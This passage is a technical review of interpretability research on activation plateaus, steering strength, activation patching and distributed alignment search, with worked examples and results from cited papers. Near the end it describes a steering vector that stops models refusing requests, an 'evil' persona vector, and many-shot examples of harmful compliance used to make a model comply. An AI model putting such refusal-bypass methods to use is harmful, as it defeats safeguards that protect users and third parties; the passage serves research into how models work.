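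The correction needed few measurements. With eight full-sized changes, the average score at $\varepsilon = 8$ was 0.948, and with sixteen it was 0.955. At $\varepsilon = 5$, where there was less to correct, the full calibration raised the score from 0.943 to 0.963.

A single multiplier works when the gradients are in the right proportions and only their overall scale is wrong. It can't add an effect that the gradients miss. Erramilli also built an artificial system of 64 components in which some effects appeared only when two components changed together. Gradients scored below 0.5 on this system with or without a multiplier, while a method that included a term for every pair predicted the responses almost perfectly.

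Real models can fall on either side. In Qwen2.5-7B, Erramilli pushed activations along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, each in a different layer, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusing. A calibrated map that simply added up the effects scored 0.9829 on new combinations. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of directions gave 0.9835, with no detectable improvement. The map was calibrated at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 and tested at 0.75, so the result shows that it can predict effects between measured strengths, but not whether it can do so beyond them.

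### Flat ground around natural activations

Calibration relies on the slope being somewhat related to the response to a larger change. In language models that relationship can be very weak, because natural activations often sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report: Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, described the effect in a small version of GPT-2. They took the residual stream at the last token of a ten-token text, near the start of the network, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from random artificial vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations, the output began to change immediately. GPT-2 is therefore less sensitive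 to small changes around activations that real text produces than around these artificial ones.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from one real activation to another:

$$h(\alpha) = A + \alpha(B - A)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model has the activation from prompt A, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has the one from prompt B. In one pair, prompt A was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet". Prompt B had "in" instead of "very", and the model continues it with "a". As $\alpha$ increased, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that similar prompts share a region and dissimilar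 ones have a boundary between them.

Training seems to create these regions. In networks with random weights, the response was nearly linear. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma. Later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so Gemma may not be an exception.

The flat part can extend a long way. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved activations towards those of other texts in steps of length 0.5. The output changed fastest at step 41 on average, after a distance of about 20, which was roughly half the typical distance of about 40 to the other activation. When they moved activations towards random vectors, the output changed fastest at step 52. Even the most realistic artificial activations they built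 from a sparse autoencoder's features had weaker plateaus than real activations.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the flatness in a larger GPT-2 to its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer has an attention block and an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. When they held the MLPs' outputs constant while moving the activation, the plateaus vanished. Holding the attention blocks' outputs constant made little difference. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and their edges sharper, so the plateaus were flattest for changes made near the start of the network.

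They also computed how strongly each MLP responds to tiny changes in its input. The response was weak on the plateaus and spiked at their edges. Using gradients therefore doesn't avoid the problem of plateaus, because the gradient is small there too.

### An important component that seems to do nothing

Suppose a component's activation moves from its value on prompt A, at $\alpha = 0$, to its value on prompt B, at $\alpha = 1$, and the gap between two logits responds like this:

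$$g(\alpha) = \frac{10}{1 + e^{-20(\alpha - 0.5)}}$$

Fully replacing the activation changes the gap by almost exactly 10, which is enough to reverse most predictions. Moving the activation a tenth of the way towards its replacement changes the gap by 0.003. Dividing that change by 0.1 to estimate the full effect gives 0.03, so the researcher would conclude that the component hardly matters. In bfloat16, rounding could hide even the 0.003 change.

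The gradient at $\alpha = 0$ avoids most of the rounding problem but predicts an effect of only 0.009. The gradient at the edge, where $\alpha = 0.5$, predicts 50. Both slopes are correct, but the actual effect is about 10.

A single multiplier can't correct this for several components. Suppose two components have the same response curve, except that one has its edge at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. Fully replacing either one changes the gap by about 10, but at the starting point the gradient for the first is about 55 times as large as for the second. Multiplying both gradients by the same number doesn't change that ratio.

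The earlier formula doesn't help either. The sharp bends near the edge make $L$ about 385, so with $\tau = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$ the formula gives a best size of 0.007, deep inside the plateau. This is the best size for measuring the slope at the starting point, but here that slope is a poor measure of the component's importance.

Using float32 lowers the smallest useful change set by noise, but not the one set by a plateau, because the plateau's edge is a property of the model. Researchers can get past that edge by making changes as large as the natural differences between prompts, as activation patching does. They can also measure the response to changes of several strengths, which would show the flat stretch and the jump. Where the response is nearly a straight line, as it was for "mist" and "dust", small changes would have worked well enough.

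### Concept directions and random ones

There is a theoretical reason to expect the edge to lie at different distances in different directions, in which case researchers could not find it once with random pushes and use that size everywhere. Language models seem to store more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, and each active concept leaks a little into many others. A model that computes with such overlapping concepts would need to suppress these leaks while still responding to a real change in one concept.

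Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this pattern. They made concept directions by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "She ran home" and "He ran home". They then rotated an activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$, where $d$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $a$:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,d$$

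They made the change at an early layer and measured how far the residual stream had moved near the end of the network, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that makes this median movement exceed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they took the largest response along each direction alone and set the threshold at half the smaller response.

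They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions. If $\varphi$ is the mixing angle, with 0 and 90 degrees meaning one direction alone, the plateau-breaking angles fit the curve

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone. The exponent $p$ measures whether pure directions have a special status. When the two angles are equal, an even mixture has to go further than a pure direction by a factor of

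$$2^{1/2 - 1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ the factor is 1, so mixing makes no difference. With $p = 2.3$ a push along the mixture has to be about 5% longer. If $p$ were infinite, it would have to be 41% longer, because the model would respond only when the push's component along one of the two concepts reached that concept's threshold.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for pairs of concept directions and 2.02 for pairs of random ones. It was also 2.02 for a second control, directions made by averaging the differences between randomly paired activations. These directions have the statistics of real activations but no shared concept. For concept directions, $p$ stayed above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and when the researchers changed the layer, threshold and text source.

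This is better evidence than the field had before, because it compares pure directions with mixtures of the same directions and so doesn't depend on one kind of direction being more sensitive than another. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that pushes towards other real activations leave the plateau sooner than random pushes do, but Heimersheim later expressed some doubt about this, after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim) introduced a better baseline for such comparisons.

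The effect is small, though it may be larger for the directions that a model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found exponents between 3 and 3.4 in an artificial network where the true directions were known. The exponents fell to 2.3–2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned with the true ones. They also allow that plateaus might be unrelated to suppressing leaks, and that models may instead have learned a more general robustness or a way of returning slightly unusual activations to their normal range.

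Tests in random directions are a poor guide to choosing the size of an intervention. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating towards the concept of wealth or gender moved the later activations further than rotating in a typical random direction did, at every angle the researchers plotted. An intervention that seems safely small in a random direction may already have a large effect along a concept direction.

### Steering across an edge

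Because of plateaus, steering by adding a vector at a fixed strength may leave one activation on its original plateau, move another onto the next, and push a third too far. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* by choosing a separate strength for each activation.

They call the flat regions basins. The model's layers bring nearby activations within a basin closer together relative to their surroundings, and spread activations apart at the barriers between basins. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, had reported similar self-correcting behaviour in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

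Finlayson and colleagues made a steering vector from the difference between the average activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. They added it to activations from English text in Llama 3.1 and checked whether the model's next token was Chinese. For the adaptive method, they moved each activation along the vector to the point in the neighbouring basin where moving slightly further would make the least difference. The table gives the results on 10,000 tokens of English text from outside Wikipedia. The rest are tokens that belong to no language, such as punctuation.

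| How the researchers chose the strength | Chinese tokens (%) | Tokens in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference between the averages | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive, by basin | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The adaptive method did better than a single tuned strength even though it didn't use the output language, which supports the idea that the basins affect the model's behaviour. But the gain was modest, and most of the improvement came from tuning a single strength. Some activations, mainly those partway through a word, produced English at every strength.

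A second experiment shows that the size of each push can understate the size of the whole intervention. Researchers usually make a model refuse harmless requests by steering it gently at every token of the request and the reply. Finlayson and colleagues instead gave one stronger push, at the first token of Llama 3's reply to "Why is the sky blue?", which moved the activation into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused, and the activations for the later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering. Many gentle pushes can therefore have the same effect as one strong push, and a researcher who reports only the strength at each token omits how many pushes there were.

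Plateaus may also explain why Anthropic's concept swaps worked more often at double strength, since some of the normal-strength swaps could have been too small to reach the edge of a plateau.

### When the push is too strong

At some strength the model stops writing sensibly, and its answers no longer say much about the component under study. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separated the effect researchers want from this damage. For each prompt they used a pair of answers, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives them probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

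$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still write a sensible answer of either kind. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the positive review from 0.06 to 0.009 and that of the negative review from 0.02 to 0.001. The model now favours the positive review by 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, but the combined probability of the two reviews has fallen from 8% to 1%. The rest has moved to other text, which might be nonsense but could also include a good review in different words. Utility would count both as a loss.

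In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference changed in proportion to steering strength at first, then more slowly, and then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Past a certain point, stronger steering therefore barely changes preference but continues to damage the output. Small changes to the model's weights produced similar curves, so the problem isn't limited to steering.

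Xu and colleagues explain the decline by supposing that strong steering takes activations away from the region that training prepared the later layers to handle. They describe the loss with a validity factor that depends on the strength $m$:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{s}\right)^{-r}$$

The validity factor $D(m)$ is 1 when $m = m_0$ and falls towards 0 as $m$ moves away from $m_0$, at a rate set by $s$ and $r$. Utility follows $D(m)$, while the change in preference is roughly $m \times D(m)$. With $m_0 = 0$, $s = 4$ and $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, doubling the strength $m$ from 1 to 2 raises the preference term from 0.89 to 1.41 and lowers validity from 0.89 to 0.71. Doubling it from 6 to 12 raises the preference term only from 1.90 to 1.97 and halves validity from 0.32 to 0.16.

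Curves of this form fitted the measurements closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings. This doesn't strongly support the explanation, because the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, including separate values of the factor's $m_0$, $s$ and $r$ for positive and negative steering. A formula that flexible could fit many smooth curves, whatever their cause.

Preference responded even to weak steering, which seems to conflict with the plateaus. The location of the change could explain this, since Xu and colleagues steered about halfway through each network, while most of the plateau experiments made changes near the start, where the flattening is strongest. Averaging may also hide plateaus. If the plateau ends at a strength of 1 for one prompt, 2 for another and 3 for a third, each response jumps suddenly, but their average climbs steadily. A smooth average curve therefore doesn't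 guarantee that a small change affects a given prompt.

The difference between preference and utility also matters for activation patching, where researchers often report the gap between two logits. Like preference, this gap compares only two answers. It can move in the expected direction while both answers become unlikely, so a strong intervention can seem to confirm a hypothesis when it has mostly broken the model. Checking the two answers' combined probability would reveal some of these cases.

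## How small a part can be replaced: neurons, directions and whole layers

Researchers don't have to choose a strength for activation patching, because the inserted activations come from a real run of the model. They still have to decide how much of the model's state to replace: everything at one layer, the vector at one token, one direction within that vector, or one neuron. Replacing a smaller part gives a more specific answer, but the rest of the state still comes from the run being patched, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. "Floor" here means the smallest part that researchers can replace without creating such a combination.

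### Replacing a whole layer

Suppose a researcher runs a model on the spider prompt and then on the similar prompt about the animal that builds anthills, and both prompts have the same number of tokens. The researcher saves the residual stream halfway through the anthill run, at every token position, and pastes it into the spider run. The later layers receive no other input, so they repeat exactly what they did in the anthill run, with no unnatural activations, and the model outputs 6.

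The researcher also learns almost nothing from it, because the result would be the same at any layer of any such model. The match is only certain for the next token. If the model generates a second token, its earlier layers will use what they computed for the spider prompt, unless the researcher replaces that as well.

Patching the residual stream at the last token alone is more informative, because it shows whether that vector already encodes the animal. But the later layers then combine "ant" at the last token with "webs" at an earlier one. Even a complete vector is only part of the model's state, so replacing it can create a combination of activations that no prompt produces.

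### Mixing two activations

Grant and colleagues prove that replacing single numbers must sometimes create unnatural activations. In their simplest case, an activation has two numbers, and the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$. The patch keeps the first number of one and the second number of the other:

$$\hat h = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \lVert \hat h - c \rVert = \sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$$

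If activations lie in a disc of radius $r$ centred at zero, then $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$ are both on its edge. Patching that combines the first coordinate of $u$ with the second coordinate of $v$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge.

If natural activations fill a disc evenly, only about 9.5% of patches between two randomly chosen activations land outside it. But if natural activations lie only on the rim, nearly every patch lands off the rim. For example, taking the first coordinate from $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the second from $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives $(0.6, 0.6)$, which is well inside the rim. The risk of creating an unnatural activation therefore depends heavily on how thin the set of natural activations is.

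The general theorem covers any number of dimensions. It assumes that patching never takes an activation out of the natural set, whichever numbers the researcher swaps. For any value the first number can take and any value the second can take, one natural activation has that first value and another has that second value. Patching the second value into the first activation gives a natural activation with both. Repeating this for the remaining numbers shows that every combination of allowed values must be natural. If the set is also convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents, it must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

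Grant and colleagues say in their main text that patching is unsafe for every shape except such boxes, but their proof covers only shapes without gaps or dents. For example, the four corners of a square aren't a box, but mixing coordinates from any two of them always gives one of the four corners.

In practice, the theorem requires that the value of one activation not restrict the values of the others. The network whose activations are always $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ doesn't meet this condition, because each activation determines the other. A rotated box doesn't meet it either, although a researcher who found the right directions could safely swap values along them. So whether a part is safe to replace depends on how it varies with the rest of the state.

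Replacing fewer numbers usually disturbs an activation less, but the worst case remains. Suppose the natural activations fill a ball in 1,000 dimensions. For some pairs of activations, a patch can land as far as $\sqrt{2}$ radii from the centre, whether it replaces 500 numbers or one, though a typical patch of one number would hardly move the activation.

### How far common methods stray

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods move activations from their natural distribution. One was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. They used it to repeat an experiment on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, with 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another was a sparse autoencoder, which they tested on the same model by replacing 2,000 activations with the autoencoder's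 reconstructions.

The third method, Boundless DAS, is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps directions instead of neurons. DAS rotates the activation with a matrix $R$, replaces some of the rotated numbers with those from another run, and rotates the result back:

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h + D\,R\,h_{\text{other}}\big]$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each rotated number that comes from the other run and a 0 for each that stays. Suppose the two rotated numbers are proportional to the sum and the difference of the original two. The activation $(3, 5)$ has sum 8 and difference −2, and $(7, 3)$ has sum 10. Replacing the first activation's sum with 10 and keeping its difference gives $(4, 6)$.

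DAS trains $R$, with the model's weights fixed, until the swaps produce the outputs the researcher's hypothesis predicts. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many directions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns this number by letting the entries of $D$ take values between 0 and 1. Grant and colleagues applied it to 1,000 activations from Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

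They compared the altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to form the other. With all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The difference was visible even in two-dimensional plots, including the one for mean-difference patching, which showed the layer where the distance was smallest.

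They point out that this alone doesn't make the methods invalid. The problem also isn't limited to replacing small parts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole vector, and its reconstruction differs from natural activations because it comes from the autoencoder rather than a real run. DAS can also produce unnatural activations, because its training rewards the right output whether or not the activation is natural, although Grant and colleagues were able to bring them closer to natural ones by adding a penalty for the distance.

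### A decision that flips for the wrong reason

The three-unit example from Grant and colleagues shows what an unnatural activation can do to a conclusion. Four activations, $h_1$ to $h_4$, feed three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1} &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
\text{unit 2} &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)\\
\text{unit 3} &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ for class A and $(0, 0, 1, 0.5)$ for class B, so a mean-difference patch from B to A adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

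| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

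The patch changes the decision to A in both cases. In case 1 it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. In case 2 it works through unit 1, which a natural class-A input also activates, so the patch looks sounder there.

Even case 2 isn't quite natural. Its fourth activation is 0.5, but in both natural class-A activations it is 0. The 0.5 contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to unit 1, and this 0.25 is the whole score. If the fourth activation were 0, the score would be 0 and the decision would stay B.

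Grant and colleagues confirm their diagnosis by moving the patched activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural class-A activations, where the flip disappears. This check is weaker than it looks because the nearest point is the midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which is the average class-A activation, and the network gives it a score of 0. The check would therefore reject a patch that landed exactly on that average. It also removes the flip in case 2, where unit 3 played no part. The activity in unit 3 is better evidence that the case-1 patch went wrong.

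### Harmless divergence, hidden pathways and dormant changes

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from harmful ways of leaving the natural distribution. A change that does not affect the later computation, such as replacing 3 and 5 with 4 and 4 when only their sum matters, is harmless for many claims.

A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or group of connected components that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active and affects the output after an intervention. Unit 3 is an example. A dormant change alters the output only in contexts the researcher does not test.

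To illustrate a dormant change, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number $k$ that stands for the context. The network now picks the largest of three scores, with ties going to A:

$$A = \text{unit 1} + \text{unit 2} + 0.5 \times \text{unit 3}, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = \text{unit 3} + k - 1$$

After the case-1 patch, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $k - 0.5$. The network picks A when $k$ is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without a patch, unit 3 is 0 and the network picks C only when $k$ exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested contexts with $k$ up to 0.7 would see the patch change the output from B to A every time, but at $k = 1$ the same patch would change it from B to C. Nobody can test a language model in every context, so researchers can't completely rule out such changes.

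Whether a hidden pathway is harmful depends on the claim. In case 1, the patch supports the claim that adding this vector can make the network choose A, which might be all an engineer who wants to control the network needs to know. It doesn't support the claim that the network normally recognises class A this way. Sometimes a researcher needs an unnatural activation, for example to check that pushing along a direction has no effect. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no complete list of harmless changes can exist until researchers settle which claims matter.

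### A direction that does more than its layer

The best-known dispute about replacing small parts concerns single directions. It began with *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), in which Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that a patch can combine two directions that have no effect when patched alone. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect later computation. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but hardly varies between natural inputs.

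Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three units:

$$x \;\to\; (x,\ 0,\ x) \;\to\; 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher moves the activation along $v$ until its component in that direction matches the other run's:

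$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{other}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

If one run has $x = 1$ and another has $x = 5$, their activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching from the second run into the first along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of the first two units, gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had replaced the third unit, because the difference in the disconnected first unit has activated the dormant second unit.

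Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

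The researchers used DAS to look for a single direction that carried the position of the names, once in that MLP and once in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that had the two names in opposite orders. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit gap between the right and the wrong name, and how often it made the model choose the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the patch reversed the average gap.

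| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in gap (%) | Reversed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Replacing the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of the gap. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect anything downstream. Removing that part should have made no difference, so they concluded that replacing the direction had switched on a dormant pathway.

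The MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers but passes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. The researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP takes part in that communication.

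They got a similar result for factual recall. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP made almost no difference. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a popular way of editing facts in a model's weights. This could explain why others had managed to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

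The residual-stream direction did much better, since removing its disconnected part had little effect. However, the researchers had to define that part as what three important attention heads don't read, because later components together read the whole vector. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream because every earlier contribution at that token passes through it.

### Is it an illusion?

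In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations will usually vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that faithfully represents something may well have a disconnected part. They regard this as a fact about network geometry that interpretability methods ought to discover.

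Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the small network, the output reads the three units with weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so only the part of a direction that points along $(0, 2, 1)$ can affect the output. For the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, this part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching with this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8, while patching with the full direction moves it to 5. Because only 20% of the effect remains, the test labels the third unit an illusion.

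But that 20% comes from the length of the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which is about 0.447. A patch's effect scales with the square of the length, here 0.2. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives a patched activation of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, the full effect. This contradicts a footnote in which Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the third unit look even more illusory.

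The rescaled test has the opposite fault in this network. It passes the misleading direction too, because the part of that direction that affects the output also points along $(0, 2, 1)$. With only one output, the test can't distinguish between any two directions that affect the output. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there, but the small network is no evidence for or against the test.

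Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are partly right. They take the 4.2% of reversed answers to mean that the experiments found nothing in the MLP, because DAS had reached about 85% on another task. They also object that the logit gap can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 started with an average gap of 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for a single direction in one component.

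The objection to the experiment on facts is more serious, because Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may therefore have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where they tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

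The two groups' real disagreement is about what the MLP does when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that it could contain two directions that both carry the position of the names but cancel each other out. Grant and colleagues give a simple example of such cancelling, in which the output is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on natural inputs. The activation $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives 1, and $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second into the first gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and an output of −1, which is just what the second input produces. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves the output at 1 and correctly shows that the pair has no effect. The larger patch gives the better answer here because it preserves the relationship between the two numbers.

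Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-2's MLPs contain strong signals that cancel each other out. It would be strange for training to produce such near-perfect cancellation in one MLP after another, and the patch works even with random weights. These are good reasons to doubt that the MLP takes part in the task, but they don't refute the more modest claim that it contains a direction which could control the answer. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which claim the patch was meant to support.

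The two sides' views have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and Nanda on the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* That version still calls the effect an "illusion" but says it is strongest when DAS has overfitted a small dataset.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) questions whether the residual stream is safe to patch. It reports that learned patches in unmodified models, on natural tasks, produce effects that the networks don't produce themselves, mostly through attention. It also re-examines the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which reduced the gap by 140.7%, while the whole vector reduced it by 123.6%. The direction therefore has a larger effect in isolation than as part of a complete, natural vector. This doesn't prove that the direction is misleading, because the rest of the vector could counteract the change.

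These effects don't require an unusually large change. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two natural activations and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the patch adds only the part of $\Delta$ that lies along $d$:

$$\lVert d\,(d \cdot \Delta) \rVert \leq \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The patch therefore never moves the activation farther than replacing the whole vector would, but it can activate a pathway that replacing the whole vector does not.

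Swapping more directions doesn't guarantee success either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search two versions of a model for the carried digit in addition problems. The method selected slightly more than half of the dimensions in each version. On 64 new pairs of problems, the swaps produced the exact predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in one version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other.

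A successful DAS result also needs a baseline, because a flexible enough search will find a match in almost any network. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the method can use any nonlinear transformation instead of a rotation, it can match any network to any algorithm. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) therefore uses only linear directions, and reports only how much better they do than random directions and a swap that doesn't target the mechanism.

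### Steered activations match no prompt

If unnatural activations are the problem, researchers might want to accept only interventions that some prompt could reproduce exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost never meets this standard. They consider a vector $v$ that the researcher adds at every token position:

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i; \Theta) + \lambda v$$

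Here $s_i$ is the current token, $\tilde r_{<i}$ are the steered activations at earlier positions, $\Theta$ is the model's weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength. The function $F$ computes the next activation from these.

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so prompts can produce only a limited set of separate points in activation space, whereas $v$ can be any real vector. If prompts could produce only the activations 0, 1 and 2.5, adding a random real number to one of them would have zero probability of producing exactly another.

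A trained model isn't random, so the proof needs more than this. For any two prompts, Mishra and colleagues define $g(\Theta)$ as the squared distance between the steered activation from one and the natural activation from the other. In models with smooth units, $g$ is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series gives its exact value near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing on. For instance, the polynomial $x^2 - 3x + 2$ is zero only at 1 and 2. Finding a single choice of weights for which $g$ isn't zero is therefore enough to rule out a match.

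The proof covers three kinds of steering vector. With a random vector, the probability of a match is zero. The same holds for the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts, provided each group has at least two prompts and their lengths and tokens vary a little. An adversary could choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next one. Earlier work showed that ordinary training preserves the property the proof relies on, so the results extend to trained models.

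Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that stops a model from refusing requests and another that gives it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones.

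When they made the search accept the closest token anyway, it usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. The model then answered that prompt as it would without steering. So the steered activations were far from those of every prompt the search tried, but usually closest to those of the original prompt. This may be because the steering vector points in a different direction from the differences between tokens, so adding more of it would not bring another token closer.

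The researchers also tried to imitate steering by putting up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the test request. With enough examples, the model often complied, much as it did under steering, but its activations moved farther from the steered ones. Another prompt might still match the steered activations more closely, since the researchers could try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

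The theorem is a much weaker objection to steering than it sounds, because it holds for any strength other than zero. Adding a billionth of the "evil" vector produces an activation that no prompt can match exactly, even though the model's behavior would not change. Since this tiny change and a large one both fail the standard of an exact match, that standard can't help researchers choose between interventions.

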